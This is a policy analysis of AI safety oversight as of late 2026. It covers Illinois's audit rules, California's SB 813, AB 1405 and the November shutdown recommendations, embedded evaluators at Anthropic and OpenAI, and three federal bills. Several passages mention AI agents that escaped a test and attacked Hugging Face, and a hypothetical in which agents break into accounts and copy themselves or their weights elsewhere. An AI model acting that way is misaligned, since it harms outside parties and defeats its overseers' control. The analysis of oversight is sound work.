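Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect its secrets, the company may require auditors to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to compare thousands of test results, so the quality of audits will depend partly on how companies use these restrictions.

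Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets in response to concerns from affected organizations, including Anthropic and the state's emergency agency.

### The audit report and its readers

An audit report in Illinois must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure
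- any important departures from them, the reasons, and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

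The sixth item is probably the most useful to an outside reader because it should show whether the auditors read test logs or only interviewed managers and collected policies.

The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the audit checks only whether it did. An auditor should notice if the company promised to test a model with its safeguards off and never did so, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework was good enough or repeat any test. If the company promised 50 trials of a dangerous request and ran 50, it has complied, even though a model that passes all 50 could still have a fairly high failure rate.

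Auditors must check compliance with the Act's ban on misleading statements, which gives them a way to look further. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was worded more firmly than the private one. An Illinois auditor would be entitled to see both and would have to consider whether the difference was materially misleading. The auditor could also ask for the settings of a test that looked odd, and might discover a setup error. DIGIT has no similar right to the private version or the test settings.

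State officials will see much less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends a redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but under the Act this access is also subject to redactions, so they have no clear right to read more than the public does. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain some. The Attorney General might get one through a lawsuit.

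The agency would therefore fail the practical test unless the auditor had found the error and the company had not redacted it. Its staff would be reading a private firm's opinion of documents they can't see. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hires an auditor in late 2028 might not publish the first report until 2029.

The developer also chooses its auditor and can switch to another the next year. The rules on financial interests don't remove the auditor's wish to keep a client, particularly in a market with only a handful of customers. A critical report can be expensive for the developer, which can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, or $3 million for a repeated violation. Developers will therefore have some reason to prefer lenient auditors and frameworks vague enough to be hard to break.

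Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial accounting, which has detailed, long-established standards, while frontier AI has little comparable. The Act doesn't assign anyone to write standards for AI audits or to approve the firms that conduct them. A New York proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would have the state license AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The proposal would also give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models, the power DIGIT most obviously lacks.

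## California's standards commission and private verifiers, 2026

Illinois will make large developers hire auditors, but its law doesn't settle who is qualified to audit them or by what standard. California took up those questions in 2026 in Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. For most of the year, the bill included an appointed commission that would write safety standards for private assessors to apply. Legislators removed the commission in the second half of August, and Governor Newsom signed the bill without it on September 9.

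### From private certificates to a commission

When McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, it had the Attorney General, rather than a commission, approve private organizations to certify AI models as safe, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Certification would have protected developers from most injury lawsuits unless their misconduct was intentional. A later version weakened this protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

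In April 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for customers could start a "race to the bottom" on standards, and doubted that the Attorney General could oversee them. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office was the wrong choice because it lacked technical expertise.

McNerney rewrote the bill in January 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission inside the Government Operations Agency, the same agency that would have written rules under the 2024 bill. The rewrite removed the legal protection for certified models and turned the certifiers into independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state approves to assess AI models. By June the bill had changed again, placing the commission in a new Business and Consumer Services Agency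 that opened on July 1, the day an Assembly committee heard the bill.

### Seven seats and two levels of standard

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for that hearing, sets out the commission's seats and the changes McNerney had accepted:

| Seat | June text | After the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor appoints | Governor appoints |
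| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor appoints | Governor appoints |
| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor appoints | Governor appoints |
| Civil society | Governor appoints | Speaker of the Assembly appoints |
| Workers' interests | Governor appoints | Senate Rules Committee appoints |
| Accountancy | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Governor appoints a practicing accountant |
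| Attorney General, or a designee | Sits by right | Sits by right |

Appointed members would serve four years and could be reappointed.

The changes to the appointments came from Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill on condition that legislators amend it. Encode wanted the Legislature to choose a meaningful share of the members so that no branch of government had "undue influence" over the standards. The Legislature got two seats, but the governor also gained the accountant's seat, so the governor's share fell only from five seats to four, still a majority of the seven.

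Only the academic member needed a background in AI safety. The business seats were open to any company that developed or used AI, so a company with no experience of building it could have qualified. Unlike the nine-member board in the 2024 bill, the commission had no seats for experts in weapons or cybersecurity. It had a seat for an accountant with experience of auditing technology, which made sense for a body that would write rules for auditors.

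The commission would have written two levels of standard. A minimum compliance standard would have helped auditors check whether a company met California law. An advanced safety standard would have helped verification organizations judge whether a company had gone well beyond the law and achieved demonstrable results.

For example, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor applying a minimum standard might confirm that a company had run the 300 trials it promised, while a verifier applying an advanced standard might ask whether 300 trials were enough and whether the testers had tried hard to get dangerous answers. No California office now judges whether a developer's tests are adequate, so the advanced standards were potentially the most valuable part of the bill.

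The commission would also have written the criteria for approving verification organizations, which the committee's staff called "effectively super-auditors". An applicant would have to show that it could identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and judge whether a model's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose. The July amendments also required competent technical staff and a way to manage conflicts of interest. The commission would have written procedures for suspending or ending the registration of ordinary auditors on grounds such as conflicts of interest, poor records and false statements in reports.

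Under another bill, an e-Safety Advisory Commission would have taken over the AI standards, and the seven seats would not have been created.

### Whether seven people know enough

The Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the commission's size. It argued that seven people could not be expected to know enough to judge standards and audit methods in every field that uses AI, such as medicine, finance, transportation and education. It pointed out that established standards organizations bring together thousands of specialists in separate committees over many years.

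This is a good argument against the bill as written, because the commission's remit covered nearly every kind of AI system subject to state law. It is weaker against a commission limited to frontier models, which would mainly need people who understand biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control and test design. Seven well-chosen members could cover those subjects, although the European Commission appointed 60 experts to its panel on general-purpose models.

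In an earlier letter, the Chamber and other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked comprehensive standards. They would prefer established organizations to write those standards, but if that takes many years, auditors would be without them for several generations of models.

The committee's staff suggested two remedies for the capacity problem. One was to give the commission more staff by integrating it further into its parent agency. The other was to have working groups draft individual standards and recommend them to the full commission.

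Working groups would add breadth fairly cheaply, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that a standard would cover. If a group proposed that 50 trials were enough to test a dangerous request, someone independent would need to notice that this was too few, and part-time commissioners without their own staff might miss it. The staffing suggestion was therefore probably the more important of the two, though the bill still named no technical staff and set no budget for them.

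Another trade group, TechNet, worried about conflicting state standards, citing an Ohio proposal for verification organizations and a Connecticut pilot program. Virginia's law on the subject only orders a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible, according to PolicyRisk.

### Guidance or regulation

The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would have to go through formal rulemaking. California's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency proposing a regulation to publish it, explain why it is needed, take public comments for at least 45 days and answer them. A separate state office then reviews the regulation, and anyone affected can challenge it in court.

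In a press release quoted in the committee's analysis, McNerney called the standards voluntary. That suggested the formal process for making regulations did not apply, but the bill did not specify what procedure the commission had to follow. Another law could later require companies to meet the standards, and a court could consider an audit based on them when deciding whether a company had been careless. The Chamber feared that the commission would in effect be making regulations without the usual safeguards. The committee's staff shared this concern enough to suggest that McNerney tie the adoption of standards to the formal process.

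Formal rulemaking would have given outside researchers a chance to point out a bad test before it became a standard, but it would also have slowed every revision by months. A reasonable compromise would be to put lasting requirements, such as the auditor's right to see raw test results, into regulations and leave the choice of tests to guidance that the state can update quickly.

### Competitors on a state board

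A board that includes people from the industry it regulates has an antitrust problem that an ordinary agency mostly avoids. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state acting as a regulator, but the US Supreme Court limited that immunity in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015).

Six of the North Carolina board's eight members were practicing dentists. After dentists complained that people without dental licenses were whitening teeth for lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters telling such businesses to stop. The Court ruled that a state board controlled by active market participants has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market.

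Two of the seven members of SB 813's commission would have come from AI businesses and one from accountancy, whose firms would compete with other auditors. The Court referred to a "controlling number" of members, which Federal Trade Commission staff later advised could be less than half, for instance if the other members routinely defer to the industry's representatives. That could easily happen on a technical board where few of the others understand the tests.

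The risk would have been lower for a voluntary standard than for a decision that kept an auditor out of the market. The simplest protection would have been to let the agency's secretary reject or change whatever the commission adopted, but the July text didn't clearly give the secretary that power.

### Secret evidence and open meetings

California's Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act requires state boards and commissions to publish their agendas at least ten days before a meeting and to deliberate in public. A majority of members can't discuss board business through a chain of emails. Boards and commissions can meet in closed session only for purposes listed in the act, such as personnel matters and lawsuits.

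A commission could write a general standard in public with few problems, but a case about a particular model would be much harder. To decide whether a verifier had overlooked answers a model gave in testing that would help someone make a pathogen, the members would need to discuss those answers. But a developer's confidential test results don't fit neatly into any of the usual reasons for closing a meeting.

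SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act would not let the commission discuss secret evidence privately, because it covers only documents. Moving the discussion to a subcommittee might not help either, since the open-meetings law also covers many advisory committees of three or more people. The Legislature could write a specific exception for dangerous test results, but SB 813 contained none. In an agency led by a single official, staff can discuss such evidence privately.

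### What Newsom signed

The commission remained in the bill until at least mid-August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) shows that the committee passed the bill on August 13 after removing only a clause that made it depend on a companion bill. The final text, which the Senate approved 37 to 0 on August 30, omitted the commission and both levels of standard.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives what remains to the Government Operations Agency:

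| | July 2026 bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules for verifiers | Seven-member commission | Government Operations Agency |
| Standards for AI models | Two levels, written by the commission | None required; each verifier proposes its methods |
| First deadline | Commission in place by July 2027 | Criteria for verifiers by January 2028 |
| Working groups | Required | Required, with AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies |
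| Must a developer hire a verifier? | No | No |
| An audit's effect in a lawsuit | Relevant but not conclusive | Relevant but not conclusive |

The law is still useful because a hospital or government buyer that wants an assessment will be able to find an organization the state has vetted. But the signed law changes who designs the tests. The July bill would have had the state write them and private verifiers administer them. Now a verifier applying for approval proposes its own tests and measurements, and the agency decides whether the verifier is competent. Judging someone else's methods takes almost as much expertise as designing them, and the law doesn't require the agency to hire anyone with that expertise.

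Officials will also learn little about what verifiers find. Every approved verifier must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its approval. The report summarizes the verifier's methods and describes changes in its governance or funding, and the verifier may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The report need not include any assessment results, so officials could not tell from it whether a verifier had overlooked a serious danger.

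The working groups are a sensible way to get advice from competing companies without putting them in charge. The dental case is less of a threat because state officials make the decisions. The companies' engineers would still have to avoid agreements with each other, for example on prices or release dates.

SB 813 expressly does not require any company to undergo an audit, but some news coverage made the new laws sound stricter than they are. CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that audits are compulsory, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* more accurately describes the system as voluntary.

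OpenAI supported SB 813 and its companion bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

### The auditor registry

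The companion bill, Assembly Bill 1405 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably have to register, but a company hired only to measure how well a model can hack might not.

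Registration is closer to a public directory than a license. An auditor gives its name, contact details, certifications, the laws it audits under, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedure, which must refer to any standards it applies. It doesn't have to pass an exam, but the law requires it to assign people who together have the skills for each audit. The law also lets the agency add professional standards by regulation, which could make the registry more like a licensing system.

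The rules on independence are more detailed. An auditor:

- may accept reasonable payment for the audit but may not have another interest that would impair its judgment
- may not audit a system that it designed or operated for the company
- may not assign someone who had major responsibility for the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months
- may not let anyone on the audit negotiate for or accept a job with the company while the audit is going on.

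An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for 12 months after the audit. The final text lets them apply the day after they finish. This is a significant weakness because developers can offer several times an auditor's pay.

Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the requirements on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's rules. If the agency finds that an accountant or firm has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Accountants have long experience of staying independent from paying clients, but the board may lack the expertise to judge whether an auditor misread a test of an AI model's biological weapons risk.

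The audit report must state the results, the evidence for them, and possible remedies for any deficiencies. It must also describe what the auditor did not assess and any gaps in its access. Disclosing those gaps would help readers see, for example, that a company had limited a review to 18 days, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

The auditor gives its report to the company that hired it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send a copy to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. After somebody reports misconduct, the agency can obtain information from the auditor, and can then remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. The law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct.

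Even a registry is fairly expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees are supposed to help pay for it, but if 20 auditors covered the full cost, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which would drive small research groups out of the market. California will probably have to use general tax revenue until the industry grows.

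### A commission by popular vote

The rival design, ballot initiative 25-0034, was much more ambitious. It proposed an independent AI Safety Commission, which the Legislative Analyst's Office expected to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. An initiative lets Californians vote directly on a proposed law if its supporters collect enough signatures, about 547,000 for an ordinary statute in 2026. The proposal did not become law, and California still has no such commission.

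The price was at least twice the highest estimate for the registry, but it was closer to what technical capacity costs. Still, $20 million is less than a quarter of what Britain's institute receives each year.

Creating a commission by initiative would also have protected it from the Legislature, which can't change an initiative statute without another popular vote unless the initiative allows it. Legislators could not have deleted the commission with a late amendment, as they did with the one in SB 813. But a mistake in the text would be just as hard to correct, and a definition of a dangerous model written in 2025 could be out of date within a year or two.

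### Regulatory markets

Private verifiers are meant to give the state access to expertise it cannot hire. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm. It licenses several private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes, and requires each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government monitors their results and withdraws the license of any that fail.

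This arrangement has advantages for regulating AI. A private regulator can pay market salaries and change a test in a week, and competition gives it a reason to keep its methods up to date. A company could also switch to a better regulator more easily than it could persuade a legislature to fix a bad law.

California has adopted only part of the regulatory model. It will license the verifiers, but it doesn't set the outcomes or require developers to hire them. Developers that expect a bad assessment can go without one, so the riskiest models could go unexamined even if the verifiers are honest.

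Requiring companies to hire a verifier would solve that problem but increase the risk of the race to the bottom that the Senate committee's staff feared. SB 813 bans payments that depend on the assessment's result, but a company can still pay its own verifier and switch to another one next time.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that it matters a great deal how verifiers are chosen, paid and checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment in which the organizers assigned auditors to randomly chosen plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported emissions just below the legal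 limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from rechecking their work. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. But the basic conflict of interest is the same, because California's laws leave companies to choose and pay their own auditors.

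In a policy framework quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, Anthropic suggested that government funding or a shared fund could partly solve this problem, since evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. New York already has a way to collect such money because it can charge large developers for the cost of its oversight office.

The government also has to decide what to reward private regulators for. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model of a regulatory market to compare incentives. They warned that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe behavior could backfire, because companies would learn how closely the regulators looked and adjust. They recommended paying the regulators unless they missed something they should have found. To run that system, the government must be able to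 discover what a private regulator missed.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic (2026) said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

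*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

Embedded assessors can find errors that almost no one would catch by reading a finished report. Because they talk to the engineers every day, they may hear that a test broke or that a team left an awkward result out of a summary. California's emergency office could not learn this from a short incident report, and a conventional auditor who visits once a year might not learn it either.

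Anthropic compared its METR arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work full time inside large banks. METR's staff have comparable access but less authority. Bank examiners work for the government, can demand records, and report to officials who can punish the bank. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and no law would stop it from ending the arrangement after a critical report.

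Redactions are a further limit, as METR found with its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The company may well have had good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding it from a government official bound by secrecy. A state that relied on the published version would know METR's conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

There are also very few organizations to borrow from. METR is working inside both companies, and Britain's AI Security Institute intends to have METR review the July 2026 incident. If California relied on METR and later had grounds to suspend it, the state would have trouble finding a replacement. SB 813 disciplines verifiers mainly through the threat of suspension, which works only when there are enough good verifiers to choose from.

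### What the state would still have to check

A state that uses private verifiers could check their work by having its own staff, or a second contractor, retest a random sample of results. If a verifier got 10% of its results wrong, retesting 20 would catch at least one mistake 88% of the time, assuming each retest is reliable. At a 2% error rate, the same sample would catch one about a third of the time, so small samples can identify careless verifiers but usually miss rare mistakes.

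The computing cost would be manageable. Rechecking 20 results with 50 runs each would cost $168,000 at $168 per run, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful hacking runs. That is less than 4% of the lowest estimate for the auditor registry. The state would also need a few specialists who could tell whether two teams' results really disagreed or the teams had set up the test differently.

Some decisions are hard to delegate to private verifiers. A verifier can estimate how often a model gives dangerous help, but elected officials or people answerable to them should decide how much danger is acceptable. The state also has to examine what nobody hired a verifier to check, such as an unreleased model that a company uses only internally. And it needs to read redacted evidence, at least when that evidence supports the main conclusion.

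Under SB 813 and AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency can approve verifiers and can investigate an auditor after a complaint. Neither law gives it the right to test a developer's model or to read assessments routinely.

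## Proposals for shutdown powers and a federal regulator, late 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services can read a developer's incident report, but it can't order the developer to stop anything. In the autumn of 2026, Governor Newsom and several members of Congress proposed letting officials halt a dangerous model or block its release. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

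Giving orders is harder than reviewing reports because a mistake in either direction does immediate damage. Shutting down a model without good reason may cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on it, but waiting for certainty may let an attack spread. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, no clear threshold exists for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and developers' safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalating a risk. Detection also depends mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, so an official would often rely on evidence from the company that would receive the order.

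### Executive Order N-9-26

Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18. A governor can't create a new power over private companies by executive order, so the order sets deadlines for state agencies and asks for advice. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and start work on the auditor registry by December 2027, thirteen months early.

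The order also gave the agency until November 16 to report on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing verifiers inside large developers' labs to carry out periodic audits and tests
- having verifiers check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would test regularly
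- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control.

The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts. Alondra Nelson was acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the US AI Safety Institute. Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer. The fourth, Gillian Hadfield, had worked with Jack Clark on a 2023 proposal for a market of licensed private regulators. The group is strong on law and institutions, but it had less than eight weeks, and its members' official biographies don't mention biological weapons or cybersecurity, where an emergency might well begin.

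### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, lists the main recommendations. They would change California law considerably:

| | Law in December 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
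| Outside testing | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The state, possibly |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power under SB 53 | The state can order one |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |

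The executive order had raised the idea of checking developers' documents against standards that a verifier considered adequate. The report instead recommends that the state set the standards. This would restore a role that legislators dropped from SB 813 when they removed its commission, and the state would need people who can judge whether a test is good.

Rif Saurous, who works at the auditor METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Having the state assign auditors would address this pressure. The report only suggests that California consider assigning auditors, but it does recommend that the state license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or lack technical skill.

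The report also proposes funding CalCompute, the public computing cluster, with a surcharge on auditors' fees. Developers couldn't skip a compulsory audit to avoid the surcharge, but they would have another reason to prefer a short, cheap one.

Lawmakers can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He wants shutdown authority and full incident reporting. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent testing.

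### Which office would give the order

The Governor of California's summary of the report gives the shutdown power to "the state" without specifying an office, board or staff size. The Government Operations Agency is the obvious place for standards and licenses, since it already has to approve verifiers. Cal OES is a more natural choice for emergencies because it receives incident reports and runs a 24-hour warning center. But neither office has staff whose job under SB 53 is to judge how dangerous a model is.

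Even a small emergency team is fairly expensive to staff. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes about five people after allowing for leave. Keeping two on duty, one for cybersecurity and one for AI models, would take ten. Paying them the British institute's top salary would cost nearly $2 million a year, not counting lawyers, secure computers or experts on pathogens.

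States may struggle to provide even that. A survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, found that many state AI offices lack staff, funding and authority (StateScoop, *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge*, 2026). Many of those offices probably deal mainly with government's own use of AI, which is easier than deciding whether to stop a frontier model.

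The trigger for the shutdown power also needs work. According to CalMatters, the power applies when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That limit seems sensible, because a developer can normally stop its own model faster than the state can order it to. But the power would have done little in July 2026, because OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own test, and it couldn't have refused to contain an attack it didn't know it was causing.

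Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" require judgment and set no standard for what evidence is enough. A law could solve part of this problem by listing events that justify an order, such as an agent attacking outside computers after its developer had tried and failed to stop it. No list will cover everything, so officials would still need some discretion.

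### One shutdown decision

Suppose a cloud company sees AI agents breaking into its customers' accounts at 9 p.m. on a Friday. It traces the traffic to a California developer and calls the state's duty officer. The officer has to find out whether the attack is still going on, which model the agents are using and whether the developer can stop it.

The cloud company can answer the first question, but answering the second will probably require the developer's logs. By 10 p.m. the duty officer should have reached an engineer at the developer who can search those logs and has the authority to stop a job. If the law doesn't require developers to provide such a contact in advance, the officer may spend the evening trying to reach one through the press office.

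By midnight, the engineers should know whether the agents belong to an internal test or a customer's account, and whether they have copied themselves or the model's weights elsewhere. Copies are the worst case, because switching off the developer's computers wouldn't stop a copy running on someone else's. The state would have to contact other companies, some perhaps in other countries.

The official in charge then has to choose whether to stop one test, all internal use of the model, or the whole public service. As a rough calculation, a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in about $55 million a day. If a one-day shutdown would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, it would be worth the lost sales at any probability of disaster above 5.5%. Losses to customers would raise that threshold, and a risk to life would lower it. Stopping one internal test costs very little,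 so fairly weak evidence should be enough to justify it.

The official should probably decide by 2 a.m. In Britain's Zero Energy test, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes to break into a simulated company network. The test made some things easier for the model, so a real attack might take longer. At the test's speed, a single agent could break into nine networks in a row in 48 hours, the time the November report would allow for reporting an incident. An emergency order therefore has to start with a telephone call, though the written report is useful for finding out later what happened.

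A part-time board could hardly make this decision. Its members would be asleep or traveling, some would have conflicts of interest, and few could read the logs securely at home. California's open-meetings law allows emergency meetings at short notice, but legislators wrote that exception with disasters and disrupted public facilities in mind.

Even a full-time commission is poorly suited to handling emergencies. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's emergency functions to its chairman, who acts alone and reports to the other members afterward.

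The same division would suit AI. A full-time director could order a halt of up to three days, and a part-time board could then meet in private to decide whether to extend it. Part-time boards are good at checking someone else's reasoning, and the members would have time to read the logs and question the developer. The halt would end automatically unless they agreed to extend it.

A 2025 ballot initiative proposed a California AI Safety Commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), its seven members would have had an executive director, staff and advisory committees, and the power to issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The developers it regulated would have paid for it through fees, penalties and yearly charges of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. Few state AI proposals have combined such strong powers with such reliable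 funding. However, the commission's remit was very broad. The text published by the California Attorney General also made it responsible for AI that could displace workers on a large scale, which requires quite different expertise.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

Besides emergency orders for models that are already causing trouble, the November report proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The idea has support inside the industry. According to a report by the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

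The simplest measure for a cap is an input, such as the computing power a company uses for automated research. The November report would require developers to disclose that figure, which an inspector can compare with the company's computing records. But a company that finds a more efficient method could stay under the limit and still speed up a great deal.

Limiting the rate of progress would address the danger more directly but would be harder to enforce. For example, METR put one indicator of Anthropic's research speed-up at a factor of 1.97. If the legal limit had been two, a small change in method could have decided whether Anthropic had broken it. A supervisory body would need staff who could defend their estimate in court against the company's researchers.

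### Three federal bills

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
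| Who tests the models | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval before release | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

None of the proposals gives the main decisions to a board. The version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that Rep. Jay Obernolte prepared in July comes closest. Its panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security on whether to grant or revoke a verifier's license. A panel on biological weapons could therefore say that a verifier's tests were poor, but it would have no formal role in deciding what to do about a dangerous model.

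The July text otherwise sets fairly demanding rules for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety framework was good enough, whereas an auditor in Illinois checks only whether the company followed it. The verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes first.

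A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This resembles the payment rule that Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommended for private regulators, and it gives the verifier a strong reason to report problems in writing.

The weak point is the definition of acceptable risk, under which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have no accepted method for weighing, say, faster drug research against a small chance of many deaths, and an optimistic estimate of the benefits could justify almost any risk.

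The July text would also fix the main gap in California's reporting law by counting theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's escaped agents would probably have qualified. Developers would have 72 hours to report, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. Each day of a violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, so hiding an incident for a month could cost $30 million.

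The proposal would restrict the regulator in two ways. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller models that became dangerous. The fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, so licensing verifiers and reading their reports would depend on money that Congress approves each year.

Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. According to Bureau of AI, the revision adds an Office of AI Security, penalties over near misses, and a guarantee that verifiers can work inside companies.

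The SAFE AI Act is stronger but exists only as a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the outline on November 19. Maloy is the only Republican among the three sponsors. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models improve and require the company to keep a set level of human oversight. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

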